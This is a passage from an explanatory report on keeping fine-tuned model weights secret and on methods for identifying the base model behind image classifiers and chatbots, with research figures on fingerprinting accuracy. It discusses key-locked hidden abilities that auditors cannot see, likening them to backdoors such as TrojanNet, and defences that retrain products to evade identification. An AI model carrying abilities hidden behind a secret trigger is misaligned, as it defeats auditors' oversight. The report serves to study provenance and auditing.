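so two computers can share the work. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) proposes that the user run the public part, Wx, while the seller's server computes BAx. The user first encrypts x with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets the server calculate with numbers it cannot read. The customer's documents stay private and the adapter never leaves the server, but the customer has to download the base model and therefore has to know which one it is. The seller must also disguise its replies, because a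 user who collected BAx for enough different inputs could work out BA with ordinary algebra. Harvey made a similar trade without any cryptography when it named Kimi K3 and kept Tenet's weights proprietary.

An enclave could hide the whole product, including the base. Administrators at a cloud company can normally read the memory of the machines they rent out, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists the theft of valuable weights among the resulting risks. An enclave encrypts that memory and can produce a signed proof of what it is running (*remote attestation*). This might also help with tracing, because a seller that fine-tuned its model inside an enclave could in principle prove to an auditor which base file it started from without showing anyone the finished weights. Gomes describes Laminator, a system that produces proofs of this kind about properties such as a model's accuracy.

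The main obstacle is the size of the models. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), enclaves have too little memory and speed to run an entire leading language model. Designers therefore run some of the work in the enclave and send the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics chips, where the machine's owner may be able to see the weights unless the designers disguise them.

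An easier measure is to encrypt the model file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a format that prevents someone who copies the whole file from using it. This guards against stray copies but probably offers less protection against an authorised customer, whose machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

### Locking abilities inside a public model

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that withholding any weights undermines the purpose of an open-weight release, and that securely distributing private adapters becomes impractical as models and the number of access levels grow. In their design, the developer publishes every weight and withholds only a key, which is a list of swaps between small working units in different layers. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. The published model behaves like any other until someone uses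 the key to rearrange its existing weights, which gives it extra abilities.

The developer has to train for both arrangements. During pretraining, the swappable 5% learns only from the rearranged model, which forces the public version to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the rest on private data, minimising

(error on the private data with the key) + β × (change in the public version's outputs)

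A larger β keeps the public version closer to its original behaviour. For a model with 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key would take up about 270 kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model.

A seller cannot add this kind of lock to a model it has downloaded, because swapping parts of a finished model destroys what it has learned. The base developer has to plan for it from the start. So the method mainly serves developers that want to publish a model while charging for some of its abilities or restricting dangerous ones. El Feghali and colleagues have tested it only on models of up to 650 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

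### Huang and colleagues' middle path

The position paper *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with banks, hospitals and government agencies that want to fine-tune a model on sensitive data. If they use a closed model, they have to upload the data and trust the vendor, however good its encryption is. If they download an open model, the data stays on their own machines. But anyone else can download the model too, including people who want help with cyberattacks or disinformation, and Huang and colleagues think this discourages vendors from publishing their best models.

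Huang and colleagues propose that vendors install closed models on the customer's own machines, for authorised users only. Someone with access to those machines could then read the weights from memory or train a copy from the model's answers. Putting the entire model in an enclave would be slow and would stop the customer from fine-tuning it. Hiding only the last layer adds little computation, but in their tests attackers could still reproduce most of what the model did. They therefore hide a few of the first layers and leave the others open for the customer to adapt.

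Huang and colleagues reason that a mistake in an early layer passes through every layer after it. An attacker who copies the exposed layers still has to train a replacement for the hidden one, and the replacement will be slightly wrong. They prove that an idealised network has a critical depth. If the hidden layer comes before that depth, the copy's output almost surely collapses, meaning that the list of numbers for each word is a multiple of the list for every other word. If the hidden layer comes later, the output does not have to collapse. The idealised network is infinitely deep and lacks some components of real models, so the case for protecting real models this way depends on tests.

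They consider three alternatives. Stricter data-protection law would reassure customers but would not stop breaches. Splitting the model between the customer's machines and the vendor's cloud would still require uploading some data for fine-tuning. They accept that open models with strong safety training could also solve the problem, but doubt that publishing them would be profitable enough.

The argument is good for a company whose weights have never been public, but much weaker for a seller that has fine-tuned a public base. The customer could compare the exposed layers with those of public models and probably recognise the base. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with random numbers in place of the hidden layers. A customer who had identified the base could instead start with the base's own early layers, which Billa found fine-tuning usually changes least. Such a seller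 would do better to hide the layers it had changed most, even though a late layer is easier for an attacker to rebuild.

Other compromises change who gets the weights, or when. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as its developer gains confidence in its safety. Gomes would publish the weights and put the safeguards in the chips that run them, because restricting access can push users towards providers with less oversight. But older chips without those safeguards would stay in use for years.

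### The open-weight objection

Advocates of open weights reply that a partial release is much less useful than a full one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the classic case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. People who hold the weights can adapt a model in ways its developer did not plan for, run it without sharing their data, and repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model. Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can also examine it more closely.

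*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared more than 250 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model, combining it with another and continuing its pretraining. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly needed the weights too. Prompting was the only use that did not need them, and it was almost all that researchers did with closed models.

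Miller and colleagues compared open models with closed ones, so their results do not show how much research would still be possible after a partial release, which depends on the option chosen. If a seller keeps its adapter private, or a base developer adds a watermark, researchers still have all the base model's weights and can do all eight things with it. If a developer withholds the early layers, customers can still fine-tune the remaining ones, but outsiders cannot compress the complete model or trace an answer through every layer.

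Locked abilities hinder independent checking more than they hinder research. An auditor without the key can run every test on the public version and learn nothing about what the key unlocks. To a customer, an ability that appears only under a secret condition looks much like a backdoor. El Feghali and colleagues name TrojanNet, a method for hiding a network inside an ordinary one, as the closest earlier work to theirs, though their purpose is different. A developer could give auditors the key, but a customer would still have to trust the developer to disclose every key.

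The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that even a complete set of weights is not enough to study or modify a model fully. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which also published the training data and snapshots of the model taken during training. Researchers added new information to the data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone. By this standard, most open-weight releases are already partial, and withholding layers would make them less open still.

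Many companies have publicly supported open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, invoked the history of open-source software, which developers around the world could study and improve. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 companies. Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly sell closed models, and Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared. The signatures are weak evidence about partial release, since a company can support open weights in general and keep its own best model closed. The letter accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and recommends targeted legal and commercial remedies. But trade-secret law and terms of use have limits, so a company that relies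 on the law alone may have little protection.

The strength of the objection depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Withholding layers is a loss to everyone else if the developer would have published the whole model, but if it would have offered only an API, an installed model with a few layers withheld gives customers more than they would have had. Huang and colleagues have the second situation in mind, and it still exists. *Media Monitor* reports that the top eight models on one prominent leaderboard were all closed in October 2026. But open models trailed by only a few months, so a bank that can accept a slightly older model can already keep its data on site and change any weight it likes.

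The objection is weak against most sellers. Researchers can still study Kimi K3 even though Harvey keeps Tenet's weights private. The objection would be much stronger if Moonshot withheld some layers of its next model, because both sellers and researchers would have less to build on.

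## Identifying the base model behind an image classifier

A seller can keep its base model secret only if outsiders cannot identify it from the product's behavior. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers, which are easier to study than chatbots because every answer is a label from a fixed list. The tester in these experiments has a list of public models the seller might have used and can send images to the product, but cannot see the product's weights or the seller's data.

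### Reading the confidence scores

In 2018 Wang and colleagues wanted to attack classifiers through their public bases, so they needed a way to find out which base a product used. Their method works on products whose seller froze everything except the last layer. That layer computes

scores = W × features + B

where the frozen base turns an image into features, W holds the new layer's weights, and B is a fixed list of offsets, one for each category. For each candidate base, the researchers crafted images whose features were as close as possible to zero. If the product uses that base, W has almost nothing to multiply and the scores come almost entirely from B. The offsets are all similar, so the product spreads its confidence nearly evenly over the categories. If the product uses a different base, the same image produces ordinary features, and a few categories get most of the confidence.

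The researchers measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every category gets the same score and close to 1 if one category gets nearly all of the total score. They built seven classifiers on seven public bases and sent each classifier ten crafted images per candidate. The average coefficient was below 0.06 for the right candidate and above 0.44 for every wrong one, so a cut-off of 0.1 separated them completely. The method also distinguished two versions of Google's InceptionV3 released about nine months apart.

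Wang and colleagues then built classifiers by following tutorials for three popular machine-learning platforms, from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. For each platform, they identified the base model of a classifier with frozen layers. Google's sample code froze all but the last layer by default and had no setting to change this.

A seller could block the method by returning only labels, because a label doesn't show how evenly the scores are spread. Training more layers also defeated the method. Wang and colleagues tried it on a traffic-sign classifier with ten of its 16 layers frozen and on a flower classifier with none frozen. The coefficient stayed above 0.839 for every candidate base model they tested, so neither classifier appeared to match any of them.

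### Matching pairs of images

Chen and colleagues later identified base models from labels alone, using the paired images described earlier. To make a pair, the tester starts with an ordinary photograph x and a candidate base F, and looks for a second image x′ that F turns into nearly the same features:

x′ = the image that minimises ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

The double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squared differences). The search starts from a plain grey image and adjusts the pixels 30,000 times, each time in a direction that should reduce the distance. The resulting image often looks like noise to a person. If the candidate model gives x and x′ different labels, the tester discards the image and tries again.

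The tester then sends both images to the product. If the product uses F, its final layers receive nearly the same features for both images and will probably give them the same label. Any shared label counts as a match, even a wrong one. For example, a classifier limited to the labels "cat" and "dog" might label both a photograph of a plane and its noisy counterpart "cat". If the product uses a different base, the two images will usually produce different features, and the labels will agree less often. After trying many photographs for each candidate, the tester picks the candidate with the highest proportion of matching pairs.

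Chen and colleagues built three products for each combination of seven public bases and six tasks, 126 in all. The tasks included telling dogs from cats, reading handwritten digits and tagging faces with 40 attributes. Two of the bases were versions of the AlexNet design from different providers. The seller froze the base in every product, and the tester's photographs came from an unrelated public collection.

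| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct base, out of 126 | Passed the stricter rule described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 | 0 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 | 32 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 | 97 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 | 125 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 | 126 |

Random guessing among seven candidates would get 18 right on average. With ten pairs for each candidate, the method reached 95.24% accuracy, and with 50 or more it could tell even the two versions of AlexNet apart.

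When the researchers used random pixels instead of photographs, they identified only 82 of the 126 bases with 100 pairs per candidate. Products tended to give all the random images the same label, so a match was weak evidence about the base. Photographs similar to the seller's data worked especially well because they drew a wider range of labels.

### How many matches are enough

Two labels can agree by luck. If a classifier with c categories answered at random, with every label equally likely, the two images in a pair would match with probability 1/c. That is half the time with two categories, a tenth of the time with ten and a hundredth of the time with 100. Chen and colleagues therefore named a base only if its proportion of matches reached

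max(1.5/c, 0.3)

and otherwise concluded that the product used none of the candidates. For two categories the threshold is 75%. From five categories upwards it is 30%, a figure they chose after trials on classifiers that sorted pictures of clothing.

The threshold is less effective at ruling out the wrong base when there are few categories. Three dog-and-cat classifiers built on VGG16 matched on 66%, 76% and 86% of the pairs made for VGG19, a closely related base. The method still identified all three correctly because VGG16 scored higher. If VGG16 had been missing from the list, the method would have matched two of the three to the wrong base. On a task with 100 categories, the same mismatch produced matches on only 4% to 13% of pairs.

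A product may also give the same label to almost any image it does not recognise. A product that labelled every image "1" would match on every pair for every candidate. One digit classifier built on VGG19 matched on 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet.

To deal with this, Chen and colleagues added a stricter rule. The tester sets aside all the matches on the most common label and counts the rest, which they call supporting matches. The probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so no label except the most likely one can have a probability above one half. If the product's answers had nothing to do with the images, the chance of k supporting matches would therefore be at most

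(1/2)^k

The probability of getting six matches by chance is 1.6%, and for seven it is 0.8%, so seven are enough to reject chance at the 1% significance level. If a product has too few supporting matches, the tester sends more pairs.

The rule only excludes a product that labels images at random, so that 1% is not the risk of naming the wrong base. A product built on a different base does not label at random, and it might respond to some pairs in the same way as the candidate because the two bases learned similar features. In the experiment, every identification that passed the rule was correct, including the 41 that passed with random pixels. But all 126 products had their true base on the list, so the best-scoring candidate was usually the right one anyway. The rule also increases the number of queries needed. Only 32 of the 126 products passed it at 140 queries, so a careful tester would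 need closer to 700.

### When the base is not on the list

In practice, testers will often have an incomplete list of candidate base models, and some products have no public base. Chen and colleagues left GoogLeNet off their list and tested 18 products built on it. Their method correctly found no match for 13. It also correctly found no match for 31 of 36 models trained from scratch. In the other ten cases, it named a base that the product did not use.

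These errors would matter greatly to a base developer looking for unlicensed users. Suppose that half of the products it tested used a listed base and the other half were trained from scratch. Even if the developer identified every listed base correctly, about one in eight of the bases it named would be wrong. If the other half instead used unlisted bases like GoogLeNet, more than one in five would be wrong. Chen and colleagues report results for the stricter rule only on products whose base was on the list, so it is unclear how many of these errors the rule would remove.

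A later method handles this problem differently. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, also craft images that resemble a chosen photograph only to one candidate base, and compare the product's labels. But they name a base only if its score stands out from the other candidates' scores. For each candidate they calculate

z = (its score − the average score) ÷ (the standard deviation of the scores)

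and accept a base if it alone has a z above 1.7. They tested 18 classifiers built on six bases, including CLIP, a widely used image model from OpenAI. They named the right base for 16 and no base for the other two. When they removed the true base from the list for six of the products, they named a wrong one only once.

The rule itself explains part of the apparently clear improvement on ten errors in 54. With n candidates, z can never exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.04 for six candidates and 1.79 for the five that remained after the true base was removed. A wrong candidate could therefore pass only if its score stood apart from four nearly identical ones. With four candidates the limit is 1.5, so the method could never identify a base model.

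Very weak evidence can also satisfy the rule. For a food classifier built on CLIP, the right candidate matched on one pair out of 50 and the others on none, which gave the right candidate the maximum z of 2.04. It would have failed Chen and colleagues' 30% threshold. Both rules need testing on long lists of candidates and on many products whose base model is not listed before anyone relies on them to accuse a company.

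Fu and colleagues' method also works when a candidate base is available only through an API. The tester cannot calculate how to adjust the pixels, so it makes small random changes to the image and observes how the features change. This takes a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues price at about $100. The tester can do the equivalent work for a downloadable base on its own computer.

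### Reusing fewer layers

A seller can copy only part of the base model. Chen and colleagues divided each base into blocks of layers, removed the last one or two blocks, and attached the seller's new layers to what was left. They still identified the base behind all 126 products after removing one block, and behind 83 (65.87%) after removing two.

The deepest layers provide most of the evidence because they are the most specific to a particular base. Early layers detect edges and textures, as Yosinski and colleagues' transfer experiments suggested, so a second image that matches a photograph of a plane at an early layer has to look like the plane. Other models will then also give both images the same label, so the shared label doesn't identify the base. At a deep layer, the two images can match while looking completely different, and usually only a model built on the right base gives them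 the same label.

A seller that reuses fewer layers makes the base harder to identify but has to train more of the network. Wang and colleagues tested a related change, freezing fewer layers, on a face recogniser. With 50 photographs per person, accuracy was 97.69% when they froze every layer but the last, and fell to 19.1% when they froze two fewer. With 90 photographs per person, freezing one layer fewer than usual lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A seller with plenty of data can therefore reuse less of its base with little loss of accuracy, but a small seller that relies on the base to make up for a lack of data may not be able to.

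The same result suggests that a base developer who withholds a model's later layers to protect them might find it harder to trace who is using the rest. Every product built on the earlier layers alone would lack the deep features that are easiest to recognise. The developer would still have some ability to trace use, since 66% is far better than the 14% expected from guessing. The effect would also depend on the model's design. Chen and colleagues split AlexNet into five blocks and MobileNetV2 into 18, so removing two blocks took away a much larger share of AlexNet than of MobileNetV2.

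Identification also generally became less accurate as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more blocks of copied layers. The correct base became much harder to distinguish from the others for three designs that use *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales features using running averages from the training data. Fine-tuning on new images updates those averages, which can shift the features even if the other weights barely change. For the remaining designs, fine-tuning the deeper blocks had less effect. Fine-tuning may therefore fail to hide a seller's base, depending on which base the seller chose.

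### Cropping and retraining

Sellers can also try to block the test. Chen and colleagues evaluated the two defences described earlier, random cropping and Wang and colleagues' method of retraining the product away from its base. They used 21 classifiers that sort images of everyday objects into ten categories. Cropping keeps 85% of each image's area and stretches the result back to full size. A classifier can usually still recognise an ordinary photograph after this, but a crafted image depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which cropping can disrupt.

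Chen and colleagues also tried to get around both defences by crafting the images from earlier layers, which retraining might have changed less:

| Defence | Bases identified, images crafted from the last block | From the second-last block | From the third-last block | Accuracy on the seller's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 77.5% |
| Random cropping | 13 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 72.3% |
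| Retraining away from the base | 7 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 79.1% |

Using earlier layers did not help the tester. Cropping is simple to add to a finished product, but it reduces accuracy for every customer and still left most of the bases identifiable. It may also be easy to defeat. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can get around a similar defence, which randomly deletes pixels, by including the same random deletions when they craft their images. A tester who knew about the cropping could probably include it in the same way.

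Accuracy was higher with the defence (79.1%) than for the undefended products (77.5%), but the comparison is unfair because the undefended products all had frozen bases, some of which suited the task badly. Those built on AlexNet averaged only 62.35%. The defence trains every layer, so it is fairer to compare it with a seller that also trained more than the last layer but didn't try to hide the base. On the same ten categories, ordinary fine-tuning gave average accuracies between 83% and 92%, depending on how many blocks the researchers trained, with about 87% for the last block alone.

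By that standard, hiding the base reduced accuracy by roughly 4 to 13 percentage points. The gain in secrecy may also be smaller than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning already makes the base harder to identify. Some of the drop from 21 identifications to seven probably came from retraining the layers rather than from the extra push away from the base.

Wang and colleagues' own tests of a slightly different form of the defence also gave mixed results. Accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69% on a face recogniser but rose from 88.27% to 91.0% on an iris recogniser. Training the face recogniser took two hours, where ordinary training took minutes. Two hours is not long for one classifier, but the seller has to repeat the training every time it updates the product. The defence did block their original identification method completely. Even with images crafted for the right base, the average Gini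 coefficient was above 0.98 for both products.

### Ordinary photographs and other tasks

*FBI* (2022) identified models with unaltered photographs instead of crafted images, in tests on more than 1,000 classifiers trained for the same standard set of categories. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, found that an even simpler test performed about as well as much more complicated ones. A model's owner collects photographs that the model mislabels and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, because any two good classifiers will get most of the same photographs right.

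With 100 queries and a 5% false-alarm rate, this test detected every suspect model that was a fine-tuned copy. It is less useful against a typical seller because it compares the two models' labels directly. If the base sorts images into 1,000 everyday categories and the product sorts skin photographs into three diagnoses, they have no shared mistakes to compare. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs and comparing the product's labels only with each other.

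Godinot and colleagues also warn that the standard benchmarks are too easy. In one, the copied models differ so clearly from the unrelated ones that almost any method does well. They add that there is no theoretical guarantee on how often fingerprinting will wrongly flag an innocent company, so estimates of that rate depend entirely on how realistic the tests are. Most of these studies used products the researchers had built themselves. *ModelDiff* (2021) correctly judged 91.7% of cases on its own benchmark of reused models, and also compared a popular public base with 35 models from Android apps.

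A seller can take a base model trained to label whole photographs and add layers that draw boxes around objects or mark their outlines, so the product may not be a classifier. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such products. The base model's owner alters ten photographs until its own model reports the same objects in all of them, while unrelated models give varied answers. The owner then sends the photographs to the suspect product, reduces each answer to a list of the objects present, and measures how similar the lists are. The full test uses ten such groups of photographs.

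Geng and colleagues tried this on 18 combinations of original task, new task and image collection. They report the probability that a model derived from the owner's scores higher than an unrelated one, where guessing would give 50%. This probability was above 80% in all 18 cases and at least 97% in 13. All the models dealt with the same categories of object, so the experiments do not show whether the test would work on a base model adapted from pet photos to X-rays. Removing part of the base model's weights before reusing it lowered the probability to below 80% in three of the six task combinations tested.

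Fu and colleagues went beyond classifiers and identified the image component of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked LLaVA to rate how similar two images were and used the ratings in place of matching labels. The correct version of CLIP ranked above six other candidates.

All of these methods work best when the product contains weights from the base. Much less carries over when a company trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. On classifiers copied this way, Geng and colleagues' test scored between 45% and 56%, about the same as random guessing. Godinot and colleagues' test of shared mistakes detected 46% of the models trained on the original's labels alone.

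## Identifying the base model behind a language model

A chatbot gives a tester more information than an image classifier does, because it answers with a string of words instead of a single label. But chatbots are harder to compare, because two copies of one model can phrase the same answer differently and a seller can change every reply by adding hidden instructions. Sometimes the tester needs no statistics, as when an exposed model name revealed the base of Cursor's coding model. Otherwise, the tester has to send text to the product and compare its replies with those of public models, unless the base developer planted a mark in advance or the tester can inspect the weights.

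### Counting matching words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes some of these choices but usually leaves many unchanged. Nikolić and colleagues therefore give the commercial model and a candidate base model the same start of a sentence and check whether both continue with the same token.

Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be". For T prompts, the agreement between a candidate base and the product is

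μ = (prompts on which both choose the same first token) ÷ T

The test compares each model's most likely token. If a product picks its words partly at random, the tester can repeat a prompt and take the most frequent first token.

A high μ proves little by itself. Nikolić and colleagues found that pairs of small pretrained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The tester therefore also measures the product's agreement with *control models*, which do similar work to the candidate but are known not to be the product's base. If the candidate is a French model for writing Python, good controls would be other French models and other coding models.

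For each control, the tester first assumes that the product agrees with the control at least as often as with the candidate. A *z-test* then gives the *p-value*, the probability of a gap this large in the candidate's favour if there were no real difference. The tester names the candidate as the base model only if the product agrees with it significantly more often than with every control.

Running several tests increases the risk that one will pass by luck, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and requires the kth to be no greater than

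0.05 ÷ (m − k + 1)

With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest, which belongs to the closest control, at most 0.05.

If there are several candidate bases, the tester first finds the model that agrees with the product most often. If that model is a control, the tester names no base. If it is a candidate, the tester names it only if it beats every control and every other candidate.

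### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts to a legal chatbot. The chatbot agrees with the suspected base on 62% of them and with the closest of ten controls on 41%. The average of the two rates is 51.5%, so if there were no real difference between them, the gap would have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The actual gap of 0.21 is 9.4 standard errors, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tries. The other nine controls are further away, so the candidate is also closer than any of them.

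If the closest control had agreed on 59% of the prompts, the gap would have been 1.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.085, and the tester would have named no base. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, the gap would have been 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.009, and the candidate would have passed. The extra prompts give stronger evidence that the gap is real, but they don't show its cause. The chatbot may be built on the candidate, or the two developers may have trained on similar text.

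### How often the test is right

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totaling over 600 public models, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters each. One collection had ten well-known pretrained models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. The other had smaller and more varied models, including some with no known parent. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the bases they named were correct (the *precision*), and they found the base of 80–90% of the derived models (the *recall*).

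With fewer prompts, precision was higher and recall lower:

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls for the reason in the invented example: a larger sample also picks up small similarities between models that have no common origin.

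Choosing better prompts helps more than adding prompts. When Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the public models, 500 prompts chosen this way worked about as well as 3,000 unselected ones. With the selected prompts, agreement between the two GPT-2 models fell from 64% to 16%.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. If all the controls are general-purpose models, two unrelated coding models can look as if one was built on the other.

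These precision figures also come from collections in which most models were derivatives. A base developer checking products across a whole market might find very few. Suppose, for illustration, that a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated products:

| Derivatives among 10,000 products | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 250 | 94% |
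| 1,000 | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 100 | 85 | 495 | 15% |

The test is no worse in the last row than in the first, but most of the companies it flags there are innocent.

Precision was close to 100% when Nikolić and colleagues tested one suspected base at a time. But they chose the wrong bases at random, so a false match occurred only if the test happened to pick that particular model out of ten or more. In practice, a developer would probably suspect a product because it behaved like the developer's own model, which makes a false match more likely.

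### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, try to detect the order in which a model was trained on its text, which two developers would not share even if they used the same text.

During pretraining, each batch of text changes the weights a little, and later changes partly overwrite earlier ones. The finished model therefore tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages it saw late in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, but some trace of the pretraining order remains.

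The tester takes passages from the base model's training data and measures how probable the product finds each one. Some passages are simply more predictable than others, so the tester corrects for this with a reference model that has no connection to the base:

score = log(probability from the product) − log(probability from the reference model)

The tester then ranks the passages by score and by their position in training, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Using a reference model cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

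Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated product's scores can match that order only by chance, however similar its own training data was. The p-value therefore measures the risk of a false alarm exactly, which Nikolić and colleagues' test cannot do.

Two independently trained models can be more alike than a model and its fine-tune, as Kuditipudi and colleagues showed with Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI. They compared one Pythia model with another that EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same data, with duplicates removed. The two models chose the same next token 79.8% of the time, while a fine-tune of the first model matched it only 77.1% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues' method would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. This is a harsh test, since the prompts came from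 those two models' training data.

In the main experiment, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Olmo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) in all but six cases. At that cut-off, a developer testing 10,000 unrelated products would expect 0.0001 false alarms, so the rarity of derivatives would matter much less.

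They also found a mistake in EleutherAI's documentation, which says that one Pythia model was trained on the deduplicated version of its dataset. The model's scores showed no correlation with the order of that data, but did correlate with the order of the original version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Such errors also affect the evidence for other methods, because researchers often rely on public descriptions to decide which models are related.

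Only someone who knows the order of a model's training data can run the test, which is the main practical obstacle to using it. EleutherAI and Ai2 published theirs, but most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. Those developers could test suspected copies of their own models, but a customer or journalist could neither run the test nor check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test also cannot distinguish between models that share a training order. Pythia models of several sizes do, so a match would not show which size a seller used.

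The test also takes many queries because the correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. The researchers used 100,000 passages for each Pythia derivative and between 1 million and 5 million for each Olmo derivative. They estimate that testing a commercial model with 8 million very short passages would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. That is cheap, but by their calculation each passage needs seven requests, and a seller would almost certainly notice 56 million requests.

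If the product returns only text, the tester can estimate probabilities by checking whether the product continues a passage with the right token. With 3 million passages and one attempt at each, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unmodified Olmo model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a base model from text a product had already published, without querying the product. One method looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the base's training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the base's training in different random orders, then checks whether the original base assigns the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained versions. This method can work with a few hundred tokens, but in small experiments it stopped working once the seller had fine-tuned the base on about 1% as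 many documents as the original training run used.

### Shared wrong answers

Chatbot answers vary, so *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, which turn a language model into a kind of classifier. It then looks for mistakes that models share, as Godinot and colleagues did with photographs. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars reconstruct a text's family tree from variants that copyists passed on.

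The tester first asks the base model 3,000 exam-style questions, rotating the four answer options so that each appears once under every letter. A question is useful if the base model keeps choosing the same wrong answer wherever it appears and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. The tester keeps the 40 best questions and asks the product each one in all four rotations, making 160 queries in total. The score is the proportion of replies that repeat the base model's mistake.

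Selecting the questions makes it much easier to tell a fine-tuned version of a base model from an unrelated model. With 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base on 32, and an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 21. With 40 selected questions, the numbers were 39 and 10.

The tester needs token probabilities from the base but only text from the product. Checking one product took 38 seconds.

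Zhang and colleagues tested 56 models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, in seven groups of eight related models. At a cut-off that wrongly linked no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, they detected 87.8% of related ones. In the example of 100 derivatives among 10,000 products, these rates would give about 88 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so about 47% of the flags would be correct.

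That 1% deserves some caution because it allows for six mistakes among the 672 unrelated pairs, and the researchers set the cut-off on the same pairs they used to measure detection. They also counted any two models from the same family as related, so a high score points to a family but doesn't show which model came first or exactly which version the seller downloaded, which a recall may depend on.

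The method's main advantage is that it works on models as sellers actually deploy them. Zhang and colleagues tested seven chat models, each under 11 other settings. They added hidden instructions, told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking, asked for step-by-step reasoning, inserted retrieved documents and made the wording more or less random. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, they still detected 93.5% of related pairs.

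First-token agreement did much worse when the tester gave a pretrained base the start of a sentence as plain text but the product received it inside chat formatting. A chat model may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. Zhang and colleagues scored both methods on the measure that Geng and colleagues used for image models, on which guessing scores 50%. Across all the bases, first-token agreement scored 55.6% and Stemma scored 96.7%. When they removed the chat formatting everywhere, first-token agreement rose to 98.8%, slightly above Stemma's 96.5%.

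The earlier signal is strong, but chat formatting can hide it, and a tester usually can't remove the formatting from someone else's product. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Nikolić and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues scored each pair by raw agreement, without the control models, which might have corrected for some of the effect.

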